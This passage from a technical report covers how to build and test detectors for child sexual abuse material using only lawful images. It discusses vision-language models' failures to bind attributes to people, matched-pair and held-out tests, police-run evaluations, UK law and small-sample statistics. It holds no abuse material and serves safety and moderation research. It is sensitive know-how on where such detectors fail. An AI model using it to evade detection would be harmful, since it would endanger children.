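The same report gives much lower error ratios than those in the example, but Google's ratio covers only hash matching, which doesn't involve judging age or conduct. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its software flagged in the EU in 2024, or 0.54%.

The social app Yubo is a closer comparison because its error ratio covers the detection of new CSAM and of grooming (the solicitation of children). The ratio was 20% in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Grooming accounted for 3,742 of the 4,484 cases Yubo identified in 2024, so the ratio may be a poor measure of its image classifier's accuracy. The European Commission also describes the ratio as the share of cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action.

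Meta's ratio was 0.12%, but the only errors it included were decisions that the company reversed after a complaint. It left out users who were wrongly flagged and didn't appeal.

An assessor should ask how a company identified its errors and what recall the detector had at the same threshold. A service can keep its error ratio low by flagging only the clearest cases, but it may then miss most of the forbidden class. The published error ratios don't come with recall figures, so an assessor can't rule this out.

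### Matching attributes to the right person

Two scores for a whole image can't show whether a child and explicit content belong together, because that requires binding, or combining the features that belong to the same object. According to the psychologist Anne Treisman's theory of human vision, attention selects one location at a time and combines the features found there. Without this step, someone looking at two coloured shapes may swap their colours. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that vision-language models process all parts of an image in parallel, without an explicit step for selecting a location, and may make similar mistakes.

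CLIP makes this mistake when it matches images to captions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could choose the correct caption for an image of two objects when the other caption swapped the objects' attributes. For example, the wrong caption for an orange square and a blue triangle would describe a blue square and an orange triangle. On three collections of computer-generated images, CLIP chose correctly 50%, 51% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

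The researchers then looked for the missing information in each vector separately, by training simple classifiers to read a particular object's attribute from an image vector or a caption vector. On combinations held back from training, the classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate with images and 99% to 100% accurate with captions. As a control, they trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. The same kind of classifier was only 66% accurate on those encoders' image vectors. CLIP's vectors therefore contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but comparing an image vector with a caption vector largely loses it.

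A zero-shot detector that uses CLIP to compare images with captions loses the pairing between objects and their attributes. A trained classifier might recover it, but the classifiers in this study learned from labelled examples of objects with their attributes. A similar classifier for the age of the person in explicit conduct would need examples showing children, which the builder can't lawfully hold. Koishigarina and colleagues also improved the matching by training a simple transformation of the caption vectors on ordinary captions and swapped versions. A builder could do that lawfully, although the transformation might not work for age and conduct.

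Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, compared CLIP with ViLT and a diffusion classifier. ViLT processes image regions and words together, whereas CLIP turns the image and the text into separate vectors. The diffusion classifier uses Stable Diffusion to judge which caption fits an image best. The researchers trained each model further on pictures of coloured shapes, then showed it pictures of two objects with five possible labels. One label correctly described one of the objects, two paired one object's colour with the other's shape, and two were ordinary wrong answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

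| Model after further training | Familiar colour-shape pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.4% | 23.4% |
| ViLT | 99.9% | 83.5% |
| Diffusion classifier | 51.9% | 73.0% |

CLIP did little better than guessing on unseen pairs when pictures contained two objects, although it recognised 91.2% of unseen pairs in a separate test with one object per picture. ViLT did much better with two objects. Pearson and colleagues suspect that the diffusion classifier scored higher on unseen pairs because those pairs happened to include fewer of the colours it tended to confuse, such as yellow and brown.

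All three models did poorly at recognising which object was on the left and which was on the right when choosing among familiar and unseen combinations. CLIP's vectors for "left" and "right" were very similar. Builders of safety classifiers may face the same problem, because determining who is involved in what also requires recognising a relation, probably a harder one.

In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the pairing without retraining CLIP. They cut each image into many overlapping pieces and split its caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog". They then matched each phrase to the piece that fitted it best and averaged the scores. Each test example had two similar images and two swapped captions, and it counted as correct only if the method picked the right caption for each image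 and the right image for each caption. The five models' average scores were between 1 and 9 out of 100 without the method and between 25 and 56 with it.

The gains varied greatly by concept. CLIP's score rose from 1.5 to 76.5 when the captions swapped colours, but only from 0.2 to 4.7 when they swapped sizes. The study doesn't cover age, which can depend on body proportions as well as local details such as skin and facial features. The large gain for colour may not carry over to age.

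Gains on ordinary photographs have been smaller. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presented a method that matches caption words to image regions. The more of a region it assigns to one word, the less is left for the others. On ARO, a test of attributes and relations in photographs, the method raised CLIP's score from 57.7% to 60.3%. A stricter test used pairs of pictures showing the same two objects in different positions, and the method had to match both pictures correctly. It succeeded on 17 of 410 pairs, compared with 4 for ordinary CLIP. This is an improvement, but a detector with so low a success rate couldn't be trusted to decide which attribute belongs to which object.

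### When a model judges each part correctly

Judging a combination involves difficulties besides binding. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested whether models recognise harm that appears only when an image and a text are read together. They paired 8,187 real images with texts, and annotators labelled each image, text and pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. For example, a photograph of a rooftop and the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like" are each harmless, but together they may suggest suicidal thoughts.

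The study tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models were about 90% accurate when the image, the text and the pair were all clearly unsafe. When a safe image and a safe text combined into something unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. That range comes from five models and few examples, probably about 40, judging by the number of comparisons between annotators. The exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

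In 34% of the errors on image-text pairs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly when given each one separately. Models also often classified a safe or borderline pair as unsafe because one part looked unsafe, such as when a disturbing historical image came with an educational question.

VLSU's percentages don't apply directly to a CSAM detector, because VLSU pairs an image with a text, while the detector has to combine two visual concepts in one image. A detector's errors also depend on how it combines its parts. If ordinary code flags every image in which both parts detect their concepts, it can't miss a forbidden image that both parts judged correctly, but it will also flag every innocent image with both concepts. A vision-language model that answers one broad question about the whole image can take context into account, but VLSU shows that it may do so badly.

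Asking models to reason in stages helped only sometimes. When Palaskar and colleagues told models to assess the image, then the text, and then the pair, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 45.8 to 54.4, but Gemini 2.5's fell from 65.3 to 64.3. Human annotators scored 91.0. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so a builder should repeat the test with current ones.

### Checking each person separately

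When an image shows several people, the software can find each one, estimate that person's age and conduct, and flag the image only if the same person meets both conditions. This would clear the school group in front of the painting if the software separates the children from the painted figure. It wouldn't help with an adult who looks 16 or with a medical photograph.

*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 524 images, mostly from the web and public collections. Each image showed three to six things of the same kind, such as people or cars, and the questions were about their colours (for people, the colour of their upper clothing). Five open models gave a wrong answer that matched another object of the same kind on 19.8% of all questions, and two commercial models did so on 7.6%. About 81% of these mix-ups involved a neighbouring object, compared with about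 60% if the other object had been chosen at random, so neighbours do seem to be a particular source of confusion.

The researchers then cropped each image around the object in question and asked about that object alone. The table shows how often four of the models still gave an answer that belonged to another object.

| Model | Whole image | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8% | 11.2% |
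| InternVL3-8B | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping more than halved the mix-ups for LLaVA but made Gemini slightly worse, perhaps because the crop removed useful context or changed the scale. The crops came from human-checked boxes. A detector would have to find the boxes itself, and overlapping people would be hard to separate.

Another approach, having the model list every object and its colour before answering, reduced InternVL3's mix-ups from 14.0% to 9.7% of all questions, but LLaVA's overall accuracy fell from 54.4% to 31.8%. The study excluded questions about demographic traits, so it didn't measure how often models assign an age to the wrong person. A builder can measure that lawfully with ordinary photographs of adults and children together.

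Per-person checks can also miss evidence that lies outside the crops, as the test on the Polish hotline's images suggested. A strict rule that requires evidence of both age and conduct in the same crop would fail if the two ended up in different crops. It is safer to keep the whole-image scores and use the per-person result to decide how urgently a reviewer should examine the image.

### Showing which region caused the flag

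A detector can also show a reviewer where the evidence is. *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (Hang, He and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method that needs no training on harmful images. Software divides the image into regions and blacks out one region at a time, and a vision-language model scores whether the image is still harmful. A large fall in the score suggests that the hidden region mattered, much as in CLUE's correction for misleading surroundings. The method then maps the regions that contributed most.

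The researchers assembled 790 images showing illegal activity, pornography, violence or extremism, and calculated their results on a random sample of 100. The method found 85.8% of the harmful elements, and 78.0% of the regions it marked were harmful. A model asked directly for the location of each element found only about 59%, but 98% of the regions it marked were harmful. The abstract describes the two methods' precision as comparable, but the new method's was about 20 percentage points lower.

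On 100 ordinary photographs, the method raised one false alarm, for a picture of a pistol. With so few images, the actual false positive rate could be about 5%. The photographs also came from a general collection, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on medical images or pictures of nudist beaches and museums.

Even an accurate map doesn't show whether an image is forbidden. It could save a reviewer time by showing that a flag came from an advertisement in the corner of a screenshot. For a medical photograph, it would mark the correct region, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether the image is forbidden.

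### Adding a relation to the rule

Instead of cropping, a builder can add a condition that links the concepts, as GUARDEN's rules do. Here, the condition would be that the person who appears to be under 18 is involved in the explicit conduct.

Choosing the question's wording requires legal advice. For example, a question only about whether the child is undressed may miss images that the law forbids. Answering the question also depends on the abilities that were weak in the binding tests.

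A relation question does little to prevent false alarms caused by misreadings. If the age part estimates that an adult in a pornographic photograph is 16, the answer will still be yes, because that person is involved in the conduct. A builder should therefore test the relation question separately on images where the two concepts apply to different people, since its effect would be hard to see in an average over all permitted images.

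### Exceptions for permitted images

Medical and family photographs need a different remedy, because the same person may match both concepts. The builder can add an exception, such as "unless the image is medical", but the facts that make an image permitted may not be visible in it. The two fathers' photographs were innocent because of why the men took them and whom they were for.

A broad instruction to be more lenient is a poor substitute for a specific exception. In a separate part of the VLSU study, Palaskar and colleagues changed Gemini 1.5's instructions to emphasise being helpful rather than harmless. The model's refusal rate fell from 62.4% to 10.4% on borderline requests, but it also fell from 90.8% to 53.9% on unsafe ones. The new instruction mostly made the model less strict overall. An exception for medical images could have the same effect if the model applies it to anything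 that looks slightly medical.

When an image might be an exception, reviewing it further is safer than passing it automatically. A service could send possible medical photographs to a trained reviewer and let the user explain the circumstances before permanently closing an account. Where the law requires a report, the review would have to be compatible with the service's reporting duties.

Appeals can correct some mistakes, but they aren't a reliable count of them. In 2024, Google received 216 appeals from EU users against account suspensions related to child abuse, and reinstated 19 accounts. The European Commission's report doesn't give the reasons, so we can't tell how many of the 19 cases involved misreadings, images of different people or permitted photographs. If a service recorded the reason for every reversal, its staff would know which remedy to work on first.

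### What the remedies could add

The earlier example can show how much each remedy might contribute. Suppose that 6,000 of the 8,000 innocent images with both concepts show them in different people, and the other 2,000 are medical or family photographs. A relation question clears 90% of the flagged images in the first group, and an exception clears 80% of those in the second. Each also wrongly clears 5% of the forbidden images that reach it and, for simplicity, affects no other group. "Better parts" means that both parts keep their recall but have one-tenth of their original false positive rates.

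| Change | Flags | Forbidden images found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44,379 | 89 | 0.20% |
| Relation question | 39,553 | 85 | 0.21% |
| Exception | 42,946 | 85 | 0.20% |
| Better parts | 10,584 | 89 | 0.84% |
| All three | 4,324 | 81 | 1.9% |

With these figures, the relation question and the exception barely affect precision by themselves, because misreadings cause most of the false alarms. They help more once the parts have improved. With all three changes, reviewers would examine about 54 flagged images for each forbidden one, down from about 500, but the detector would miss about nine more of the 100 forbidden images.

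## Testing without access to the forbidden class

A builder can count false alarms on lawful images, but has no forbidden images for counting misses. The best substitute is a sequence of tests that get steadily closer to the real task. The early tests use harmless images, so the builder can run them as often as needed. An authorised body must run the last test, which uses real CSAM, so a detector should reach it only after passing the others.

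### Holding out a harmless combination

The first test checks whether the detector can recognize two concepts together when no training image contained both, using a combination that anyone can legally photograph. Suppose the concepts are "shows a person under 18" and "wears a doctor's white coat". The builder trains the detector's parts on adults with and without white coats and on children without them, then tests the detector on children in white coats. White coats are a good choice because a model could learn to treat them as a sign of adulthood, just as it could with explicitness.

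A low score may not be due to the missing combination, because children in white coats might be hard to recognise anyway. To check, the builder should train a second copy of the detector on all four combinations and test both copies on the same new images. If the first copy finds 70% of the children in white coats and the second finds 92%, the gap in the training data lowered detection by 22 percentage points. If both find 70%, the gap didn't lower detection, and the detector's parts need improvement.

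An encoder may handle one combination well and another badly, so the builder should repeat the test with several different second concepts and report the worst result as well as the average. Unusual combinations are best, because a downloaded encoder may already have been trained on many images of children in white coats. The photographs are lawful but still need care. Coelho and colleagues cite UNICEF guidance that strongly advises against collecting children's images online without proper consent.

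*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* describes a partial test of this kind. The researchers trained a detector to sort add-on files for image generators by whether their training pictures showed children, youths or adults. They then tried it on 270 files trained on mixtures of adults and children, which were not in the detector's training data. Its score for "child" rose steadily with the share of children in the mixture and passed the halfway mark at about 55%. On 627 files about unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, it did not confidently predict any age group. These results are encouraging for the age component of a composed classifier, but the study varied only age, so it didn't test a conjunction of concepts.

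### Matched pairs

A detector can pass the first test for the wrong reason. For example, if all the images of children in white coats show fancy-dress parties, it may be recognising the party balloons. The next test therefore uses pairs of images that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature that should change the decision.

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) built 1,510 such pairs by editing unsafe images from the LlavaGuard collection. Each came with a written policy and an explanation of why the image broke it. For each image, GPT-4o wrote a short instruction for removing the unsafe feature, and the editing model FLUX Kontext produced four edited versions.

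Editing models often change too much or too little. GPT-4o therefore wrote about five yes-or-no questions for each edit, some about details that should have changed and some about details that should have stayed the same. It then answered them from the edited image, and the software discarded the image if any answer was wrong. In one case, it rejected an edit because a flag had changed as well. This check removed 72% of the edits. The researchers inspected the rest by eye and rejected 23% of them.

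Helbling and colleagues then gave several vision-language models one image at a time, along with a policy containing all the rules needed to judge it, and asked whether the image was safe. They report that no model exceeded 76% accuracy, and the best published score on the pairs is 73.0%. Guessing would give 50%. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy on original collection | Accuracy on pairs | Recall on pairs | False positive rate on pairs |
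|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.3% | 73.0% | 64.2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 72.9% | 69.9% | 61.7% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.9% | 67.0% | 47.0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 13% |
| InternVL3 14B | 62.5% | 57.9% | 20.9% | 5% |

The paper describes the drop from the original collection to the pairs as about five points, but the average across all eight models in its results is closer to three. The low recall is more worrying. By far the most common error was to label both images in a pair safe, which means the model either missed the decisive feature or gave it too little weight. Larger models in the same family did worse than smaller ones, mainly because they flagged fewer images. A different threshold would help with that, but the pairs were harder than the original images across a range of thresholds.

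The encoder may be part of the problem. Helbling and colleagues compared the vectors that the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA 1.5 produced for the two images in each pair. The more similar the vectors were, the more likely LLaVA was to misjudge the pair. If an encoder barely encodes the decisive feature, better wording in the question may not help.

The pairs were also useful for training. The researchers trained simple classifiers on vectors from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and another encoder, using only 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited, safe version of each unsafe image improved both F1 and AUROC on held-out images. This makes sense because a classifier trained on so few examples can easily rely on the background, but the background can't separate two images that share it. Having more training images may also have helped.

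A builder can't apply this method directly to CSAM because it starts with an example of the forbidden class. Helbling and colleagues only edited unsafe images into safe ones, partly because the results looked more realistic. Editing in the other direction would create CSAM. The builder can instead make pairs for each part separately, within the open cells. The age part can use matched, non-explicit photographs of adults and children. The conduct part could pair an explicit image of an adult with a version edited to be non-explicit. The builder must never change the apparent age of anyone in an explicit image.

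A fair score counts a pair as correct only if the detector gets both images right. A detector that flags everything, or nothing, gets half the images right but scores zero on pairs.

### A set of four that neither part can solve alone

Matched pairs remove some shortcuts but can introduce others. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a request to a vision-language model is supposed to be unsafe only because of the accompanying picture. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and unsafe if it shows spoiled food.

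In all five public benchmarks checked, a classifier could predict many of the labels from the picture alone. A classifier given only coarse colour statistics had an AUROC of 0.895 on MOSSBench, 0.989 on VLGuard and 1.000 on MMSafeAware. Colour statistics were little use on VSCBench and MSSBench, but a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, did better there. Trained on the vectors for the pictures, without any information about the requests, it reached 0.876 to 0.899 on new pictures.

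Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove this shortcut by building their own pairs from MOSSBench. They attached one harmless and one harmful request to each of 198 photographs, so a probe could no longer tell the requests apart from the photograph alone, but it could still use their wording. A probe given the request with a plain grey image instead of the photograph had an AUROC of 0.9645, slightly better than the 0.9390 of a probe given the request and the photograph. Obvious words such as names of weapons weren't the main cause, because the grey-image probe did just as well on the 133 pairs that contained no word from a list of 80 hazardous terms.

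The solution was to vary both things at once.

| | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this dish?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Harmless | Harmless |
| Spoiled food | Harmless | Unsafe |

Zhang and colleagues made 600 groups of four like this from MSSBench and measured how often a probe gave the unsafe case the highest score in its group. A probe given only the picture must score both spoiled-food cases the same, and a probe given only the request must score both questions about serving the same, so neither can be right more than 50% of the time.

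(Ordinary AUROC over all the cases would be a poorer measure here. A probe that sees only the picture can rank the unsafe case above both fresh-food cases and tie with the third harmless one. This gives it an AUROC of 2.5 ÷ 3, or 0.833, which looks respectable.)

The next table shows how often probes on two models ranked the unsafe case first.

| What the probe reads | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
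|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 46.8% | 43.3% |
| Request only | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Picture and request, encoded separately and joined | 93.0% | 85.9% |
| Picture and request, encoded together | 95.8% | 93.0% |

The last row shows that the models' vectors contain information about both the picture and the request. The models may have understood how the two relate, but the row above shows that this is not the only possible explanation. In that test, the researchers encoded the picture and the request separately, placed the two vectors end to end, and trained a probe on the result, so the model never saw the two together.

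This works because a conjunction can be detected by adding scores for its parts. If spoiled food adds 1 to a case's score and a request about serving it adds 1, the unsafe case scores 2 and the other three score 1, 1 and 0. A simple probe can learn this sum and rank the unsafe case highest without using any interaction between the picture and the request. No such sum would work if the rule were "exactly one of the two is present". Encoding the picture and the request together improved performance by only 2.8 points for the larger model and 7.1 for the smaller one.

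This result is mostly encouraging for a composed detector, which also recognises two things separately and then combines them. But the probes had trained on all four kinds of case, including the unsafe one. A builder should train on the other three and use the complete groups of four only for testing. In the white-coat example, each group would contain an adult and a child in the same setting, each with and without a coat, and the detector would have to score the child in the coat highest.

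A detector can pass the set of four by adding two scores, so the set can't test binding. The builder should add pairs of images that each show an adult and a child, with the coat on the child in one and on the adult in the other. A detector that only adds two whole-image scores will get about half of these right by chance, however accurate each score is.

The training and test sets also must not share images. When Zhang and colleagues split MSSBench by the wording of the request, 58.5% of its records shared a picture with the training set. Someone could then recover every test label by looking up the image's file size. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B seemed to find 88.0% of unsafe cases with this split, but it found only 29.9% when the test pictures were new. All versions of an image, and preferably all images of the same person, should therefore be on the same side of the split.

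Good results on one harmless dataset may not carry over even to another harmless dataset. Probes trained on either VSCBench or MSSBench and tested on the other had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67. Only a test on real forbidden material can show how well a detector works on the forbidden class.

### Letting an authorised body run the detector

Before the final test, the builder should freeze the detector, including its model files, thresholds, questions and combining rule. A police force or hotline can then run it on its own computers and return only totals. The most useful totals are the number of images that triggered both parts, only one part, or neither. Suppose that, out of 50 forbidden images, both parts respond to 45, only the conduct part to three, only the age part to one, and neither to one. The builder learns that recall is 90%, that the age part missed four images and that the conduct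 part missed two, without receiving any images, vectors or individual scores.

The authorised body doesn't need to spend much time on false alarms, because the builder can measure most of them on lawful images. If the builder adjusts the detector after seeing the totals, the same 50 images no longer provide an independent test.

Coelho and colleagues recommend involving the police much earlier than this. In their protocol, researchers first ask officers which features of the real material matter and what practical limits a tool would face. They then define a proxy task with its own public data and scoring, measure how well existing models do on it, and try to design a better one. The police test the result on real material, and their findings help researchers choose the next proxy task.

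The researchers tried the protocol on recognising types of room, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, a task unrelated to age or nudity. They chose it because officers and earlier interview studies had reported that surroundings and objects can provide important clues. Labelled police images are scarce, so they used a model that needs only five labelled examples of each room type. It compares a new image's vector with the examples and chooses the closest match, with no further training. The best of the eleven such methods they compared was 73.5% accurate on public photographs.

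A Brazilian federal police agent labelled 374 images by room and ran the model on these and two larger police collections. The researchers supplied the code and never handled the images. They had the police run only the model that had done best on public photographs, and only once, to limit the officers' exposure.

| Task on police images | Images in collection | Source of the labelled examples | Accuracy |
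|---|---|---|---|
| Type of room | 374 | Public photographs | 43.4% |
| Type of room | 374 | Police images | 63.4% |
| Six categories, including CSAM and adult pornography | 4,592 | Police images | 50.8% |
| CSAM or not | More than 2,000 | Police images | 65.4% |

The first row is closest to what the builder of a composed detector would face, because all the labelled examples were public. Under the same arrangement, the model was 69% accurate on public photographs. That figure isn't quite comparable with the 43.4%, which gives each type of room equal weight, but the loss is clearly large. Officers had already warned that bedrooms in the public collection often looked like pictures from a magazine.

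In the other rows, the model compared each image with real police images, and in the last two the labelled examples included CSAM. These results depended on examples of the forbidden class, although the model's weights didn't change. They also suggest that rooms alone are a weak clue. When the researchers merged the six categories into two, one of which contained known and suspected CSAM, accuracy averaged over the two was 53.4%, barely better than guessing. The study is more valuable for showing that police and researchers can run such a test safely.

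### What the law allows

New laws on testing AI probably won't remove a builder's need for a police partner, at least in the UK.

On 12 November 2025, the government proposed changes to what was then the Crime and Policing Bill, which already contained a power to authorise tests of whether image generators could produce CSAM. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained that the new clauses would extend that power to other abuse content, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Until then, companies that tested their models for such material were breaking the law or taking a significant legal risk.

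The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* sets out the controls. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations that create the defence, but not each organisation that receives an authorisation.

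The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government, and the power took effect two months later. Ministers still have to make the regulations, and the defence will cover only tests of technology that might create prohibited material. The UK government gives the example of an organisation that holds an abuse-image generator to find out what it can do. An authorised tester might use a detector to sort a generator's output, which would provide some evidence of recall on artificial images. But a detector doesn't create material, so testing one on a collection of real CSAM seems to fall outside the defence, and a builder would still need a police force or hotline for that test.

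American researchers, who have no such defence, have also relied on authorised bodies. When Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a way to recognise add-on files made for generating CSAM, such bodies kept the files and all related data. This limited their testing. Partly for security reasons, the researchers measured each file's response to only four samples of random noise for the FLUX image generator, instead of the 512 they used for two other generators.

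In the European Union, the law varies by country. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish possession of abuse material "without right", which leaves room for national exceptions, including for police work and scientific purposes. The European Commission proposed a replacement in 2024, so a builder needs current advice for each country involved. The tests on the Polish hotline's isolated server show that such an arrangement is possible in at least one member state.

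### How much a small test can show

Authorised tests often include few forbidden images. If a detector finds 45 of 50, its measured recall is 90%, but another 50 images from the same source could easily give 84% or 96%. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true recalls that are reasonably consistent with the result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates its two ends as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

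where p is the measured recall, n is the number of forbidden images and z is 1.96. For 45 of 50, the interval runs from 79% to 96%. At the lower end, the detector misses about one forbidden image in five, and at the upper end about one in 25.

| Found | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

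A perfect score on a small test set is uncertain too. The method of Suriyakumar and colleagues recognised every CSAM-related file for all three image generators, but there were only 18, 34 and 74 such files, so the confidence intervals for the detection rate extend down to 82%, 90% and 95%. The researchers sensibly present the results as evidence that the files can be told apart, rather than as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

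An assessor should also check which sources of uncertainty a published interval includes. Coelho and colleagues report 63.4% accuracy on rooms, with a margin of 0.09 points. That margin reflects variation across 10,000 random choices of which images to use as labelled examples, all drawn from the same 374 images. The uncertainty from having only 374 images is about five points either way.

Small tests are especially poor for choosing between detectors. If a second detector finds 42 of the same 50 images, its interval is 71% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first detector's. Counting the images on which the two disagree is a better comparison. Suppose the first detector found three images that the second missed, and the second found none that the first missed. If the detectors were equally good, a result this one-sided would still happen a quarter of the time, which is also the chance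 that three coin tosses all land the same way.

All these intervals assume that the images are independent, but abuse images often come in series that show the same child in the same room. A detector that recognises one image in a series will probably recognise the others. In the extreme case, it finds either all of a series or none of it, and 50 images from ten equal series provide no more information than ten independent images. Finding 45 of the 50 then means finding nine of the ten series, and the interval widens to between 60% and 98%. The authorised body should therefore report the number of series as well as the number of images.

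## Precision and recall beside classifiers trained on real examples

Police forces and hotlines have run a few detectors on real abuse images, which allows a rough comparison of three designs. The first combines models for individual concepts, trained only on lawful images, using a fixed rule. The second also trains its concept models on lawful images, but an authorised body trains a small model on real abuse material to combine their outputs. The third is a classifier trained on real abuse material throughout. No published study seems to have run all three on the same images.

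### A fixed rule on police images

Macedo Neto (2019), in *CSAM Detection based on Age Estimation From Faces*, tested the first design on RCPD, a collection held by the Brazilian Federal Police. (Laranjeira and colleagues analysed the same collection.)

| Images in RCPD | Number |
|---|---|
| CSAM | 836 |
| Adult pornography | 286 |
| Other images of children | 402 |
| Other images of adults | 106 |
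| No people | 508 |

An image counts as CSAM here if it shows a child of up to 13 and contains nudity or sexual activity, whoever is nude. The test therefore doesn't require a classifier to link the nudity or sexual activity to the child, and it avoids the ages that are hardest to classify. In 108 of the images labelled adult pornography, the youngest person is in the 15-to-20 age group, so flagging a 16-year-old would count as a false alarm.

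The rule flagged an image when the score from OpenNSFW, Yahoo's pornography detector, was at least 0.3 and an age model classified at least one face as a child's. The rule's recall was 63.6% and its precision was 80.7%, which works out to a false positive rate of about 10%.

Much of the recall was lost because some images don't show a child's face. Only 664 of the 836 CSAM images do, so even a perfect face-based age part would find only about 79% of them. The age part recognised 72.3% of images that show a child's face, and the conduct part recognised 95.2% of images with nudity or sexual activity. If these rates held on CSAM and the two parts' misses were independent, the detector would find about 55% of it.

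It found 64%, so there is no sign that either part did worse on the forbidden class than on other images. A few of the hits may have come from adult faces that the age model misclassified as children's. But the design probably helped too, because the age model received only a cropped face and so couldn't use the explicitness of the rest of the image as evidence of adulthood.

Macedo Neto also tested two tools that the police already used. NuDetective, which looks for skin, had a recall of 82.5% but a precision of 47.5%, and flagged 155 of the 508 images with no people in them. LED, which looks for known files, had a recall of 59.2% and a precision of 75.3%. Its recall was close to the new detector's because the images came from real cases and the police already knew many of them, but LED would find far fewer new images.

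### A small model trained in custody

*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested the second design on the same collection. *Proxy Tasks Ensemble for Explainable Inference in Sensitive Data* (Ernesto, Avila and colleagues, 2025) had tested an earlier version only on a public collection without abuse images.

The police ran each image through seven existing models, each of which performs a proxy task. One detects nudity, one detects poses, one detects objects, two recognise types of place, one estimates age and gender, and one measures skin tone. For most of these models, the researchers used the vector that the model computes just before its final answer, because it contains more information than the answer. For age and gender, they used the face that looked youngest, or a row of zeros if the software found no face.

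The researchers joined these outputs end to end into a vector of 7,041 numbers for each image, then compressed it to 753. They trained XGBoost on the labelled vectors to separate CSAM from everything else. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

Only the XGBoost model was trained on abuse images, so the researchers can share the rest of the system while the police keep that model. The system is built "without forbidden examples" only in the looser sense that no one outside the police saw the images.

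The researchers also trained XGBoost on vectors from DINO, a general-purpose encoder, to test whether specialised parts helped. The table gives results for the compressed vectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of permitted images that the detector passes.

| Test | Input | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | All seven models | 87.5% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
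| Cross-validation | DINO | 85.5% | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Validation | Best combination | 91.2% | 89.2% | 91.9% |
| Held-out test | Best combination | 84.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| Held-out test | All seven models | 78.2% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| Held-out test | DINO | 86.5% | 77.5% | 86.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the 91.9%, but the held-out result of 87.0% is a better estimate. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven models, and the 91.9% is the best combination's score on the images they used to choose it. Some of its lead was probably luck, which disappeared on images that weren't used in the choice.

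The held-out test is small. The published percentages fit a set of 156 CSAM images and about 272 others, with the best combination finding 131 of the CSAM images. The 95% interval for its recall is 77% to 89%. This test doesn't settle whether the combination is better than DINO, which found four more CSAM images but raised about 12 more false alarms. In cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of the data in turn, the seven models beat DINO in all five rounds, so they probably have a slight advantage.

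RCPD also contains several images of some people. If images of the same person were in both the training and test sets, all of these results are somewhat too high.

Recall was still much higher than the 63.6% that Macedo Neto's fixed rule reached at similar precision. But the newer system also had a newer nudity detector, more components, and a way to flag images without faces, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from training on real material. The police could measure that with little extra work by applying a fixed rule to the newer models' outputs on the same held-out images.

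(The paper's own comparison lists a recall of 64.6% and a precision of 68.6% for the older detector. Those figures don't fit the accuracy of 79.8% listed beside them, whereas the figures in the thesis do.)

### What each part contributed

Ernesto and colleagues also trained XGBoost on each model's output alone.

| Model used alone | Balanced accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|
| Nudity | 90.5% |
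| Places, using the method of Coelho and colleagues | 85.7% |
| Objects | 82.9% |
| Poses | 82.3% |
| Places, using a standard model | 75.3% |
| Age and gender | 52.1% |
| Skin tone | 50.2% |

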